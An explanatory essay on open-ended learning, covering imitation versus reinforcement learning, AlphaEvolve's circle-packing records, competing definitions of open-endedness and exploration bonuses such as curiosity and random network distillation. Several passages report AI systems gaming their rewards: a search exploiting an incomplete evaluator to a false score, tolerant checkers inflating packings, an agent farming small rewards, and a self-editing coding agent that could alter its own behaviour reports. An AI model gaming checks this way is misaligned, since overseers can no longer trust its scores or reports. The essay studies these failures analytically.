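# Open-ended learning as a route to superhuman capability, and how to reward solutions nobody can specify in advance

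## Why would a system have to explore in order to surpass human experts?

Open-ended learning is learning that keeps producing results that an observer finds new and can learn from, with no fixed end point. Biological evolution is the standard natural example, and the growth of human technology is another. Some artificial intelligence (AI) researchers now think machines will need open-endedness to outperform people in all areas, a claim Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024) make in the title of *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*. Large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, learn from text that people have already written, and good text may soon run short. They think more text would not be enough anyway, because a system that goes beyond human knowledge will eventually have to make its own conjectures, test them against some source of evidence,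 and discard the bad ones.

Superhuman capability here means performance above the best human experts. It is narrow if it holds in one domain and general if it holds across most domains. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, was narrowly superhuman. Hughes and colleagues define general superhuman capability as performing a wide range of tasks at a level no human can match, and they say explicitly that a program like AlphaGo doesn't reach it by playing more Go.

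### Learning from people, learning from consequences

Imitation learning trains a system on a record of what people did. The record might hold the moves of professional Go players, or a large part of the internet. For a language model the training step is easy to state. The model receives the beginning of a passage and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one); the training algorithm then adjusts the model so that the token the human actually wrote becomes more probable. Over a whole passage this amounts to minimising

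$$-\sum_t \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1}),$$

where $x_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $p_\theta$ is the probability that the model, with parameters $\theta$, gives it. On average this quantity is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the frequencies with which human writers continue such passages. So the target of the training is human behaviour, mistakes included. A language model that has had only this training is a base model.

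An imitator might still surpass the experts it learns from. No one has read all of chemistry and all of law, and a model that predicts both literatures well might combine them in ways their writers never did. People disagree about how far this can go. But training a model to imitate people does not reward it for exceeding them. A model that perfectly predicted the moves of Go professionals would almost never play a move that they almost never play, however good the move was.

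Reinforcement learning needs no such record. It has an agent, which takes actions in an environment, and a reward, which is a number the agent receives in response. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Finds A Way*, give the example of a household robot that earns positive reward for bringing a mug closer to the sink and negative reward for breaking it. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy. Training looks for a policy with a high return, which is the reward added up over time, usually with later rewards counting for less:

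$$G = r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots, \qquad 0 \le \gamma \le 1.$$

Nothing in this set-up refers to how a person would carry the mug, so if an odd grip works better than any human one, it gets more reward and training favours it.

But the agent has to come across the odd grip first, which means balancing exploration against exploitation, a long-standing trade-off in reinforcement learning. Exploration is trying actions or ideas whose value is not yet known, to learn about them. Exploitation here means using whatever has worked best so far, not exploiting a loophole. A robot that only exploits will keep repeating the first tolerable route to the sink, while one that only explores will break many mugs because it never settles on what works.

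In games, a system can improve a great deal through self-play, which means playing against copies or earlier versions of itself. The opponent gets stronger as the system does, so there is always something to learn. The rules of the game determine who won, which makes them a verifier, a procedure that judges a proposed solution. Proof checkers, software test suites and laboratory experiments are also verifiers. In an interview that Dharna and colleagues reprint, David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, describes self-play as a long accumulation of "micro discoveries" in which the system tries variations, keeps what works, and builds the next variation on that.

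Today's language models combine the two kinds of learning. Developers first train a base model on text. One later stage is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which the model makes many attempts at, say, a mathematics problem. An automatic verifier marks each attempt, and training makes the successful ones more probable. In much of RLVR, somebody already knows the final answer and the model explores only ways to reach it, but the problem is harder when nobody knows the answer.

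### What a designer can and cannot write down

Imitation trains a system to reproduce results that people have already achieved and can therefore demonstrate. By exploring, the system can reach results that people have not achieved, so nobody can describe them in advance. Its designers must still reward it for something measurable, so they generally use a proxy reward, a signal that stands in for the true objective. The true objective is what the designers want, whether or not they can write it down.

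Proxy rewards typically fail through specification gaming, or reward hacking, in which a system scores well on the stated objective in a way its designers did not intend. Dharna and colleagues give the example of a robot whose designers want a clean house and reward it for reducing visible clutter. It could earn that reward by stuffing things into the wrong cabinets. The same optimisation also produces the successes. It led AlphaGo to Move 37 of its second game against Lee, a move that generations of players had learned not to make. Training a system to avoid surprising solutions would therefore prevent moves like this one as well as reward hacking.

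Saying that nobody can specify the answer leaves unclear what is missing, because a designer might specify three different things.

- **The solution itself.** This could be a finished design, a worked proof or a demonstration by an expert. Where designers have enough of these, imitation will do.
- **A test that recognises a solution.** Shown a candidate, the test returns pass or fail. The designer need not have any idea what a passing candidate looks like.
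- **A direction in which to search.** This is a way of ranking candidates, including candidates that all fail, so that the search has something to follow.

A single number often serves as both a test of success and a direction for improvement, which makes the two easy to confuse. A combination lock has a perfect test, since it either opens or doesn't, but it gives no direction, since a code with one wrong digit feels the same as a code with four. There can also be direction without a test, as readers may agree that each draft of a novel improves on the last even though none of them has a test for a masterpiece.

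AlphaEvolve is a Google DeepMind system in which language models repeatedly rewrite computer programs and an automatic evaluator scores the results. In *AlphaEvolve*, Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) say that the human defines "What?" and the system works out "How?". The "What?" is code that gives any proposed solution one or more scores. When Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, tried the system on 67 mathematical problems, they found it strongest where the score was smooth enough to improve in small steps. Elsewhere it sometimes struggled, even with a correct test.

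### Twenty-six circles in a square

One of the problems in the AlphaEvolve paper shows all of this on a small scale. Place 26 circles inside a square of side 1 so that none overlap and the sum of their radii is as large as possible. The circles may differ in size. If circle $i$ has centre $(x_i, y_i)$ and radius $r_i$, the task is to maximise $\sum r_i$ subject to

$$r_i \le x_i \le 1-r_i, \qquad r_i \le y_i \le 1-r_i, \qquad \sqrt{(x_i-x_j)^2+(y_i-y_j)^2} \ \ge\ r_i+r_j .$$

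A solution is therefore a list of 78 numbers. An obvious first try is a five-by-five grid of equal circles, each of radius 0.1, with a twenty-sixth circle in one of the gaps. The grid contributes 2.5 and the gap has room for a radius of about 0.041, so the sum is 2.541. The sum cannot exceed $\sqrt{26/\pi} \approx 2.877$, because the circles cannot cover more than the area of the square, and for a given total area the sum of the radii is largest when they are equal. The best possible sum is somewhere between these two figures.

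| Arrangement | Sum of radii |
|---|---|
| Five-by-five grid plus one small circle | 2.541 |
| Best known before AlphaEvolve | 2.634 |
| AlphaEvolve, May 2025 | 2.635863 |
| Best known, October 2026 | 2.635983 |
| Ceiling from area alone | 2.877 |

Novikov and colleagues report the improvement as 2.634 to 2.635. The longer figure for AlphaEvolve comes from *ThetaEvolve* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2025), which presents an open-source system of the same type. Packomania, a website that collects records for packing problems, lists the latest value. The arrangement has no symmetry, and its entry includes no proof that no better one exists.

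So nobody can write down the best arrangement. But checking whether an arrangement is valid takes only 104 comparisons between circles and walls and 325 between pairs of circles, which a computer finishes at once. AlphaEvolve's own checking function, which *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026) reuses, does little more than loop over the circles and the pairs. Valid packings are also easy to rank, because the one with the larger sum of radii is better.

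Even so, Wang and colleagues added some direction of their own. Their system trains a language model while it searches, and they penalised failed attempts by degree: −0.4 if the model proposed no edit to the program, −0.2 if the program produced no packing, and −0.1 if the packing broke the rules. They also penalised any program equivalent to one already in the database. Most changes to a near-record program make it worse, so the model could otherwise learn to keep returning the current best program instead of exploring.

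The new arrangements are superhuman in one sense, since they beat everything people had published, but those people had computers too. Packomania's keeper recalls his own program improving on many of the hand-posted records around 2011. Research Campus MODAL's *Team Sets New Records in Mathematical Optimization with FICO Xpress* reports that a group there beat AlphaEvolve's circle-packing results with conventional optimisation software within weeks of the AlphaEvolve announcement. Any search method, learned or not, can use a clear objective and a test that takes little computation, whereas a system that only imitated people would have had no better packing to copy.

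The test still has a weak point. Computers store most numbers approximately, so two circles that exactly touch may appear to overlap very slightly, and programmers commonly allow a small tolerance. According to Wang and colleagues, AlphaEvolve's checker allows none, while OpenEvolve, an open-source imitation, lets circles overlap or extend outside the square by up to a millionth. They say this creates "slightly different optimization problems".

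With a tolerant checker, a packing can score higher without any new discovery. Adding half a millionth to every radius in a valid packing of 26 circles makes touching circles overlap by one millionth, which the checker allows, and raises the sum of the radii by 26 × 0.0000005, or 0.000013. That is more than twice the gain of about 0.000006 when Packomania replaced its record for 26 circles on 27 July 2026. Wang and colleagues, who used the tolerant checker, dealt with the problem by shrinking every radius by a millionth and confirming that their packing still comfortably beat AlphaEvolve's.

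A worse evaluator allows cruder exploits. *Harness-Aware Self-Evolving* (2026) deliberately started its system with an incomplete evaluator, and the system reached a score of 35.46 on the same kind of packing task, while a separate, correct check gave 0. Adding boundary and overlap checks lowered the score to 2.607. The search later found a candidate that showed a tolerance of one hundred-millionth was still too loose. A person would easily notice that a sum of 35 is wrong, since area alone limits it to 2.877, but would find it hard to tell a false gain in the fifth decimal place from real progress.

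Circle packing is close to an ideal case because its true objective fits in three lines of algebra. Few things that people want from a superhuman system can be specified so easily. Novikov and colleagues exclude tasks where someone would have to test candidate solutions by hand in an experiment, which rules out a good deal of science. Even for tasks AlphaEvolve can handle, *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months uncovering constraints they had not thought to state and finding rewards that led the system to valid solutions.

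Is exploration the only way to surpass human experts, or could imitation, pooled knowledge and scale also be enough? And if a system does have to explore, how must it be rewarded when the people who write the reward cannot say what they hope it will find?

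## What makes learning open-ended, and does any system qualify?

Whether a system keeps producing new results depends on who is observing it and over what period, but much of the literature specifies neither. Sigaud, Baldassarre and colleagues (2023) report in *A Definition of Open-Ended Learning for Goal-Conditioned Agents* that more than 200 machine-learning papers used the term "open-ended learning" in 2022, and that very few of the papers with the term in their title tried to define it. Hughes and colleagues proposed a definition in 2024 that specifies both the observer and the period. Other definitions classify some systems differently, including AlphaGo.

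### Harder to predict, but easier with study

In the definition, a system produces a sequence of artifacts and an observer tries to predict them. The artifacts might be a laboratory's research papers, or the successive policies of a program learning Go. After studying the first $t$ artifacts, the observer predicts a later one, artifact $T$. The loss $\ell(t,T)$ measures how far off that prediction is, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages over any randomness in the artifacts.

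A system shows novelty if

$$\forall t,\ \forall T>t,\ \exists\, T'>T:\quad \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T')]>\mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)].$$

In words: let the observer stop studying at any point, and pick any future artifact. Somewhere beyond it lies another that the observer would predict even less well. A system is learnable if

$$\forall T,\ \forall\, t<t'<T:\quad \mathbb{E}[\ell(t',T)]<\mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)],$$

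which means that an observer who has seen more of the earlier artifacts predicts a given later one better. The system is open-ended for that observer if it is both novel and learnable. Physics is a rough example. A student who knows only Newton's mechanics would find Maxwell's equations hard to predict and quantum mechanics harder still, but reading the earlier work helps with the later.

Hughes and colleagues use the noisy television, a thought experiment from research on exploration, to show why open-ended learning requires both novelty and learnability. The losses in this table are invented. Reading along a row tests for novelty, and comparing a system's two rows tests for learnability.

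| System | Artifacts seen | Loss on artifact 30 | Loss on artifact 40 | Loss on artifact 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Television showing noise | 10 | 5.4 | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| | 20 | 5.1 | 5.1 | 5.1 |
| Television switched to random channels | 10 | 5.0 | 6.0 | 7.0 |
| | 20 | 5.0 | 6.0 | 7.0 |
| Improving player | 10 | 4.0 | 6.0 | 8.0 |
| | 20 | 2.5 | 4.5 | 7.0 |

The television showing noise fails on novelty. A viewer can gradually learn how often each dot is bright or dark, which lowers the loss. But after any given amount of viewing, frame 50 is no harder to predict than frame 30, because the remaining uncertainty is due to chance.

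Suppose somebody keeps switching the set to an arbitrary new channel. Each switch may surprise the viewer, but the old channels carry no information about the next one, so more viewing doesn't help and the set fails on learnability. The rising losses in the table assume that the channels get stranger over time. If they were all drawn at random from one fixed distribution, the viewer's average loss would level off after the first switch, and the set would also fail on novelty under a strict reading of the formula.

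Only the improving player qualifies as open-ended. Its later games are harder to predict than its earlier ones, but an observer who has watched more of its games can predict the later ones better.

The novelty condition is weak, since losses of 0.9, 0.99, 0.999 and so on would satisfy it even though an observer would soon stop noticing the difference. Learnability is very strict because each extra artifact has to help predict all the later ones, so Hughes and colleagues suggest a looser version in which a longer history may occasionally make a prediction worse. They also restate the definition in terms of compression, and conjecture that the two definitions are equivalent under suitable conditions. In the compression version, the observer encodes each artifact in as few bits as possible, using any patterns the earlier ones revealed. A system is open-ended if later artifacts take more and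 more bits given a fixed history (novelty), but any given artifact takes fewer bits as the history grows (learnability).

### Who is watching, and for how long

Hughes and colleagues imagine a system that keeps designing aircraft. A mouse might find every design new but could never learn the principles behind them. A student of aerospace engineering finds the designs new and learns from them, so the system is open-ended for the student. An alien with vast knowledge of aerospace understands the designs but finds nothing new in them.

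AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo, learned Go by self-play. Its style eventually becomes so strange to an ordinary club player that studying it no longer improves the player's own game. An expert can keep learning from it for longer. An oracle that already knew the best possible strategy, and judged each version of AlphaZero by how well it did against that strategy, would never find any version novel.

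The observer's loss function also determines what counts as interesting. A research student cares about a paper's method but not its typeface, so a laboratory that varied only its typefaces would show this student nothing new. The only restriction is that the observer must choose the loss without knowing the system. Otherwise, an observer could discard the system's artifacts, invent others, and call the system open-ended based on those.

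Observers also stop watching at some point. Hughes and colleagues call a system finitely open-ended if it meets both conditions, novelty and learnability, up to some time horizon, and infinitely open-ended if it meets them on every timescale. Someone reading Wikipedia in a well-chosen order, from simple articles to difficult ones, might find it open-ended for years, until they began to forget what they had read. A reader who has forgotten what a derivative is gets less help from earlier articles in understanding the chain rule, so learnability fails. If the same person had only the articles on elliptic-curve cryptography, they would run out of material much sooner, and novelty would fail instead.

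Whether a system is open-ended therefore depends on the observer, but it can be measured once an observer is chosen. Researchers could ask people to predict a system's next artifact and track their errors, or use a language model as the judge. Hughes and colleagues instead judge existing systems by argument and by results from earlier papers.

If people can no longer understand a system's results, the system stops being open-ended for them, even if it is still improving. This is a problem for anyone hoping to reach superhuman capability through open-ended learning. Hughes and colleagues accept this consequence and conclude that a system worth building has to help its human observers understand what it produces.

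### Definitions that disagree

Before machine-learning researchers took up the subject, it belonged mostly to artificial life, the field that simulates evolving creatures. Its simulations tended to settle down or go round in circles, and researchers wanted to know what biological evolution had that they lacked. Soros and Stanley (2014), in *Identifying Necessary Conditions for Open-Ended Evolution*, proposed four conditions:

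1. A creature may reproduce only if it meets some minimal criterion, and meeting it must take some doing.
2. New creatures create new ways to meet the criterion, as trees did for giraffes.
3. The creatures themselves determine where and how they interact with the world.
4. Nothing in the way the simulation represents a creature limits how large or complex it can become.

Soros and Stanley deliberately left any measure of fitness off the list, because nobody knows in advance which discoveries will lead to further ones, and ranking creatures against one another may close off a promising path.

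They tested the second condition in a simulated world called Chromaria. Each creature is a coloured shape that starts at the centre, moves about, and gets one attempt to plant itself. It succeeds if the surrounding colours roughly match its own. A creature that succeeds may reproduce, and its body stays in place as a patch of colour where later creatures can plant themselves. In the control version, creatures could not sense one another, only the coloured border and white background that were there at the start.

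Soros and Stanley ran each version five times in each of two worlds, for 50,000 reproductions. When creatures could see one another, new colours and planting sites spread across the map; otherwise, evolution stagnated. The average variance in the creatures' positions was about 1,273 with visibility and 380 without it in one world, and 1,579 and 625 in the other. This is good evidence that the second condition matters in Chromaria, but much weaker evidence that every open-ended process needs it. The experiment did not test the other three conditions, and Soros and Stanley do not claim that the four together would be enough.

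Their conditions concern how to build a system, whereas Sigaud and colleagues, like Hughes and colleagues, define open-endedness by what an observer sees. Sigaud and colleagues call a process open-ended if, at any time, it will later generate something the observer considers new, so it must produce infinitely many different things. They deliberately isolate this one property and acknowledge that it rules out little. An agent whose goal is to count to an ever-larger number qualifies for an undemanding observer. So does one that aims for higher and higher speeds, even if those speeds only approach its maximum. A stricter observer can require things to be "substantially new", or require new kinds of goal and not only new goals of one kind.

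Their definition also needs an infinite time horizon, so no experiment could confirm that a system meets it. Sigaud and colleagues suggest plotting how many new goals an agent has found and extrapolating. The agent is open-ended if the total keeps rising, even slowly, rather than approaching a constant. Another method, which they take from earlier work, leaves an agent alone in an environment for a long time and then gives it tasks drawn at random from that environment. This measures what the agent has learned, but not whether it would ever stop learning.

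They say the main limitation of their definition is that it doesn't require the agent to get better at anything. *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning* (Zhu and Van Roy, 2026) makes the same criticism of Hughes and colleagues' definition. For example, a game-playing program could keep inventing surprising styles of play, each easier to follow for someone who knew the previous one, without ever winning more often.

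Zhu and Van Roy ask instead how much an agent has to know to do as well as it does. They work this out for bandits, which are among the simplest problems in reinforcement learning. At each step the agent picks an action and receives a noisy reward, and its choice has no effect on the situation it faces next. An unknown parameter $\theta$ determines the average reward $\bar r_\theta(a)$ of each action $a$. They define the bit-equivalent of a reward level $\rho$ as

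$$B_\rho=\inf_{A:\ \mathbb{E}[\bar r_\theta(A)]\ge\rho} I(\theta;A),$$

where $I(\theta;A)$, the mutual information, measures how closely the choice of action depends on the parameter. So $B_\rho$ is the least information about the environment that anyone would need in order to choose actions worth $\rho$ on average. They then take the average over the first $T$ steps,

$$\bar B_T=\frac1T\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}B_{\mathbb{E}[R_{t+1}]},$$

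where $R_{t+1}$ is the reward for the action at step $t$. An environment is open-ended if some agent can make $\bar B_T$ grow at least in proportion to $T$.

Most familiar bandits fail this test. With eight actions, three bits are enough to name the best one, so the bit-equivalent never exceeds three, however long the agent plays. A bandit with infinitely many actions also fails if their values are independent draws from the same distribution. In $T$ rounds an agent can try at most $T$ actions, and naming one of them takes at most $\log_2 T$ bits, which is about 10 after a thousand rounds and 20 after a million.

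The bandit they construct to pass the test is in effect an endless row of switches. Each switch has a hidden value, drawn from a bell curve with mean −1 and standard deviation 1, and the reward is the sum of the values of all the switches the agent turns on, plus noise. Turning on an untested switch lowers the reward by 1 on average, so an agent can't do well by guessing. But about 16 per cent of the switches have positive values. An agent that knew the value of every switch in some stretch of the row, and turned on only the positive ones, would gain an average of about 0.083 per switch in that stretch, and there are always more switches to investigate.

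Thompson sampling is a standard method that draws a random guess at $\theta$ from the agent's current beliefs and acts as if the guess were true. It fails here because it guesses about infinitely many switches at once and would turn on infinitely many of them. An agent that considers only the first $M$ switches never gets beyond $M$ bits. The agent that succeeds starts with a few switches and adds more at a suitable pace. Zhu and Van Roy show that the reward doesn't have to be unlimited, since a variant in which each reward is either 0 or 1 is also open-ended.

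The next table applies the three definitions to the same cases. The papers discuss only some of these cases; the other verdicts follow from the definitions.

| Case | Sigaud and colleagues | Hughes and colleagues | Zhu and Van Roy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting upward for ever | Yes, for an undemanding observer | No, once the observer has seen the rule | Does not apply without a reward |
| Player with ever new styles that never gets stronger | Yes | Yes, if studying old styles helps to predict new ones | No |
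| AlphaGo | Not strictly, since its possible policies are finite in number | Yes, for human experts | No, if each complete strategy counts as one action |

The last verdict extends a definition that Zhu and Van Roy restrict to bandits. To apply it to Go, one could treat a complete strategy as a single action and its win rate against a fixed opponent as the reward. The number of strategies is finite, so the bit-equivalent has a ceiling, though one too high for any program to come near. Their definition does not yet cover environments in which actions have lasting effects, so it leaves out nearly all the systems that people call open-ended. The definition of Hughes and colleagues is the most usable of the three for comparing actual systems, provided that someone checks separately whether the new artifacts are better than the old ones.

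### AlphaGo qualifies with a fixed goal

Hughes and colleagues count AlphaGo as open-ended, even though its only goal throughout was to win at Go. The artifacts are the policies it produced during training, and the observers are expert players. The later policies were novel because they chose moves that professionals would almost never have played. They were also learnable, because people who studied AlphaGo's play won more often against it. Further training kept producing policies that could beat even a person who had learned from the earlier ones.

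In an interview that Dharna and colleagues reprint, David Silver describes the same thing happening over time in AlphaGo Zero, a later version. During 40 days of training, the program found the standard corner sequences that human players had refined over centuries. It then dropped some of them for sequences of its own, which top players now study.

So an open-ended system can have a goal. Its series of results has no fixed end point, and a fixed goal can sustain a long series if the problem is rich enough and the opponent keeps improving. Go is finite, though, so the series must stop somewhere, as the example of the oracle who knows perfect play shows. A system can also keep producing discoveries and still leave large gaps. Hughes and colleagues point to a later search that found strategies which beat reimplementations of AlphaZero and were simple enough for amateurs to learn.

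### Systems that make their own tasks

In self-play, the opponent gets stronger as the player improves. Outside two-player games, the next challenge has to come from something else, and several teams have built systems that both generate tasks and learn to solve them.

POET (2019) trains a population of agents, each in its own terrain. It creates new terrains by making small random changes to existing ones, and looks for terrains that are challenging and on which the agents perform differently. It periodically moves agents between terrains, so that a skill learned on one can help on another. Some agents learn to cross terrain that agents trained directly on it never master. Hughes and colleagues count POET as open-ended, treating each agent and its terrain as one artifact. The random changes make new terrains hard to predict, but because each change is small, a terrain's ancestry is a good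 guide to what it looks like. However, POET describes its terrains with a limited set of parameters, so Hughes and colleagues expect it to stop producing novelty once its agents can cross every terrain those parameters allow.

Random changes alone waste a lot of effort on tasks that are too easy or impossible. Unsupervised environment design, introduced in 2020, replaces them with a teacher that picks tasks for a student. The teacher can aim for high regret, which is the gap between the best possible return on a task and the student's return. Regret is zero on impossible tasks, where nobody could do better than the student, and on tasks the student has mastered. Computing regret exactly requires the best possible policy, which nobody has. PAIRED, the first system of this type, instead trains a second agent on the same tasks and uses its score in place of the best possible one, so the accuracy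 of the estimate depends on how well the second agent performs.

Other systems estimate regret from the student's own record or replace it with a simpler score. They can rank tasks by $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability that the student succeeds at the task. This score is 0.25 for a task the student completes half the time, 0.09 for one it completes nine times in ten, and zero for one it always or never completes. Researchers also call this score learnability, but it measures how useful a task is to the student, not whether an observer can predict the artifacts. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (Mitsides, Faldor and Cully, 2026) reports that earlier work found the usual proxies for regret correlate poorly with actual regret.

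AdA, a DeepMind agent, trained on a much larger scale in a simulated three-dimensional world called XLand2. The world offers 25 billion task variants, which differ in layout and game rules, and training favours those from which the agent can learn most. The longer AdA trained, the more unfamiliar tasks it could handle, either at the first attempt or after a few tries. A human observer would have found its new abilities surprising, but the order in which the tasks came up would have made their growth easier to follow. After about a month of training, however, the novelty began to level off. Hughes and colleagues therefore call AdA finitely open-ended, with a time horizon of about a month, and think that with ten times as much computing it would almost certainly stop qualifying as open-ended.

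The 25 billion tasks lasted about a month because many were variants of one another and they didn't offer enough variety. AdA could handle a wider range of environments when either the agent or the set of tasks was larger, which suggests that the agent and its environment have to grow together.

One way to enlarge the world is to describe tasks in code, which can express far more than a list of parameters. But most possible programs describe worlds that nobody would find interesting. OMNI-EPIC therefore uses a language model to judge which tasks are interesting, on the grounds that a model trained on human writing has learned much about what interests people. Hughes and colleagues would call this model a proxy observer, because it is part of the system and steers it towards artifacts that the real observer, outside the system, should find novel and learnable, though the real observer may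 still disagree.

According to Mitsides and colleagues, OMNI-EPIC showed that a system can find environments that are each novel and learnable, but it did not order them so that each prepares an agent for the next. Their own system, DiCode, tries to supply that order for a single difficult game, Craftax, in which an agent must gather resources, make tools and fight its way down through dungeons. Faldor worked on both systems.

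DiCode begins each cycle with a level that the agent solves at least half the time. If that level already has variants, the agent must be solving them less than a quarter of the time. A language model receives the level's description and the agent's success rates, then writes a description of a new level, followed by its code. The code can change the map, the agent's starting equipment or the rules of combat. DiCode discards programs that crash in a quick trial run. The agent trains on a mixture of new levels, old levels and the original game, which always makes up 20 per cent of the training.

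The agent's average return in Craftax was 17 per cent higher than that of the best competing method, and it sometimes won late-game fights that earlier methods never won. The language model also began removing resources it had previously supplied, which made the levels harder as the agent improved.

DiCode needed a correction to its reward before any of this could work. Craftax gives small rewards early on for things like eating and gathering materials, and the agent collected those instead of pursuing the goal the language model had designed the level around. This wasted the level and made the feedback to the language model unreliable, because a level that was too hard looked the same as one whose goal the agent was ignoring. Mitsides and colleagues added a bonus for reaching the goal, worth at least twice the agent's average return in the original game during the previous cycle, so that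 reaching the goal always gave the largest reward available.

DiCode is less clearly open-ended than its use of the word suggests. Its fixed goal doesn't rule it out, as AlphaGo shows, but the results above measure how well an agent plays Craftax, not whether an observer keeps finding new things in the levels. The levels also all run on the same game engine, so although they can vary far more than POET's terrains, they can only contain things the engine can simulate.

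In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent rewrites its own code, and the artifacts are its successive versions. A rising score on a fixed set of programming problems would show that later versions are better, but not that they are novel or learnable for anyone reading the code. The score also can't show further improvement once it reaches 100 per cent. And an agent that can edit its own code may be able to edit the part that reports on its behaviour, in which case the score could rise without the agent improving.

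### Can a model trained on fixed data qualify?

Hughes and colleagues say that contemporary language models are not open-ended, for the same reason that the noisy television is not. Developers train a model on a fixed collection of text, and the patterns in that text must be learnable, since the model learned them. An observer who can learn them too will eventually find nothing new except random variation.

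The argument holds for an observer who can model the whole training set, which no human can. A model that has read most of the internet may keep surprising a person for a lifetime, and Hughes and colleagues concede that it can appear open-ended to people when the subject is broad enough. They reply that its limits show on narrower tasks, such as those that require planning. But they were judging the models of early 2024, and language models have become much better at planning since. The formula gives a firmer reason to deny that a fixed model is open-ended, one that doesn't depend on the observer's abilities. If the model answers requests of the same general kind independently, its thousandth answer is on average no harder to predict than its tenth, so it fails the novelty requirement for every observer.

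But people seldom use language models that way now. A model's answer depends on the text in its context, and if that text includes its earlier attempts and their results, its answers are no longer independent. Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that this breaks their argument. They suggest that a model could keep recombining ideas in its context indefinitely if something outside the model checks which combinations are valid. An early example is Voyager, a 2023 system that plays Minecraft. A language model proposes tasks and writes code to carry them out, and the system saves working code in a library for later use. The model's parameters never change, so everything the system learns is in the library.

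Retraining weakens the argument further. Developers regularly train models on new data, some of it from the models' own conversations with people, so the training text isn't fixed over several years. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards moves even further from a fixed dataset, because the model learns from its own attempts.

Whether a language model is open-ended on its own therefore tells us little about whether a system containing it is. Open-endedness also depends heavily on the problem, as AlphaEvolve shows. With its language models, evaluator and database of earlier programs, AlphaEvolve has everything that Hughes and colleagues require. But when the problem is to fit 26 circles into a square and maximize the sum of their radii, the square's area caps that sum and so limits what AlphaEvolve could go on finding.

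## How does a system search when it does not know what it is looking for?

The simplest way to explore is to act at random now and then, and to repeat whatever earns a reward. Suppose a game requires 20 choices, each between two options, and gives a reward only if all 20 are right. Random choices succeed with probability $2^{-20}$, or about once in a million attempts. If the game ended at the first mistake, a player who remembered earlier attempts would need at most 21, because each failure would reveal one more right choice.

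Rewards are sparse when they come only after a long run of correct actions. The standard test of exploration under sparse rewards was the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, whose first level is a pyramid of 24 rooms full of traps. According to *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017), the player earns the first points only after climbing down a ladder, jumping to a pole and then to a platform, climbing down again, jumping over an enemy and climbing another ladder to a key. DQN, a 2015 DeepMind system that learned to play many Atari games, explored by occasionally acting at random, and it scored 0 after 200 million frames of play.

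*Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) notes that a random player picks up the first key once every few hundred thousand steps and leaves the first room once every few million. But later rewards can be hundreds of steps apart even for a perfect player, and the chance of reaching one at random shrinks with every additional step.

### Paying for novelty

An exploration bonus, or intrinsic reward, is extra reward that the training process gives for novelty, surprise or learning progress. The agent then learns from the sum

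$$r_t = e_t + i_t,$$

where $e_t$ is the reward from the game and $i_t$ is the bonus.

One way to set the bonus is to count how often the agent has been in each state $s$ and pay

$$i_t = \frac{\beta}{\sqrt{N(s)}},$$

where $N(s)$ is the count and $\beta$ sets the size of the bonus. The square root comes from statistics, since the uncertainty in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of observations. A fourth visit earns half as much as the first, and a hundredth visit earns a tenth. As familiar places lose their value, the agent does better by moving on.

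Exact counts are no use in a video game, where the same screen almost never appears twice. Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016), in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, replaced them with pseudo-counts. They trained a model that gives every screen a probability $\rho$, and looked at how far that probability rises, to $\rho'$, once the model has seen the screen one more time. The pseudo-count is

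$$\hat N = \frac{\rho\,(1-\rho')}{\rho'-\rho}.$$

If the model only records frequencies, and a screen appeared in 3 of the first 10 observations, then $\rho = 3/10$, $\rho' = 4/11$ and the formula returns exactly 3. A model that generalises also gives a positive count to an unseen screen that resembles familiar ones. With this bonus, an agent learned to get through 15 rooms of Montezuma's Revenge within 50 million frames, and one run reached 6,600 points.

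Another kind of bonus rewards surprise. The agent's model predicts the result of each action, and the bonus is larger when the prediction is worse. Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, point out that this goes wrong if the model has to predict every pixel. Nobody can predict how each leaf on a tree will move in a breeze, so an agent could earn the bonus forever by watching leaves that have no effect on it.

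Their model therefore predicts only a summary $\phi(s)$ of each screen. To produce the summaries, they trained a network on a different task, which was to work out from two successive screens what action the agent took between them. The leaves don't help with that task, so the network has no reason to keep them. The bonus is

$$i_t = \frac{\eta}{2}\,\bigl\lVert \hat\phi(s_{t+1})-\phi(s_{t+1})\bigr\rVert^2,$$

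where $\hat\phi$ is the predicted summary and $\eta$ is a scaling factor.

Pathak and colleagues tested the curiosity bonus in a nine-room maze from the game Doom, where the only other reward was for finding a vest 270 steps away. An agent without the bonus never learned to find the vest, but the curious agent always did, even when random noise covered 40 per cent of its view. When it started 350 steps away, the curious agent succeeded in 66 per cent of runs, though each method was run only three times.

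They also trained an agent on Super Mario Bros. with no reward from the game, only the bonus for surprise. It learned to dodge and kill enemies, probably because dying early limited what it could see, and it crossed more than 30 per cent of the first level. Then it came to a pit that takes a precise sequence of 15 to 20 key presses to jump, which it could only find by guessing. It never got across, so it never received a bonus for anything on the far side.

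Burda and colleagues made the prediction task simpler, in a way that looks odd at first. Random network distillation (RND) uses two neural networks. The first has random parameters that never change, and it turns each screen $x$ into a list of meaningless numbers $f(x)$. The second, $\hat f$, learns to reproduce those numbers for the screens the agent has seen. The bonus is the error

$$i_t = \lVert \hat f(x)-f(x)\rVert^2 .$$

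The second network is accurate only on screens like the ones it has trained on, so its error measures how unfamiliar a screen is. The same screen always gives the same numbers, so the answer never depends on chance.

One agent trained with this bonus and no game score found 21 of the 24 rooms. Agents that also received the score averaged 8,152 points, compared with 4,753 for an average human player. Burda and colleagues believed theirs was the first method to beat the average human score without using human demonstrations or the game's internal state.

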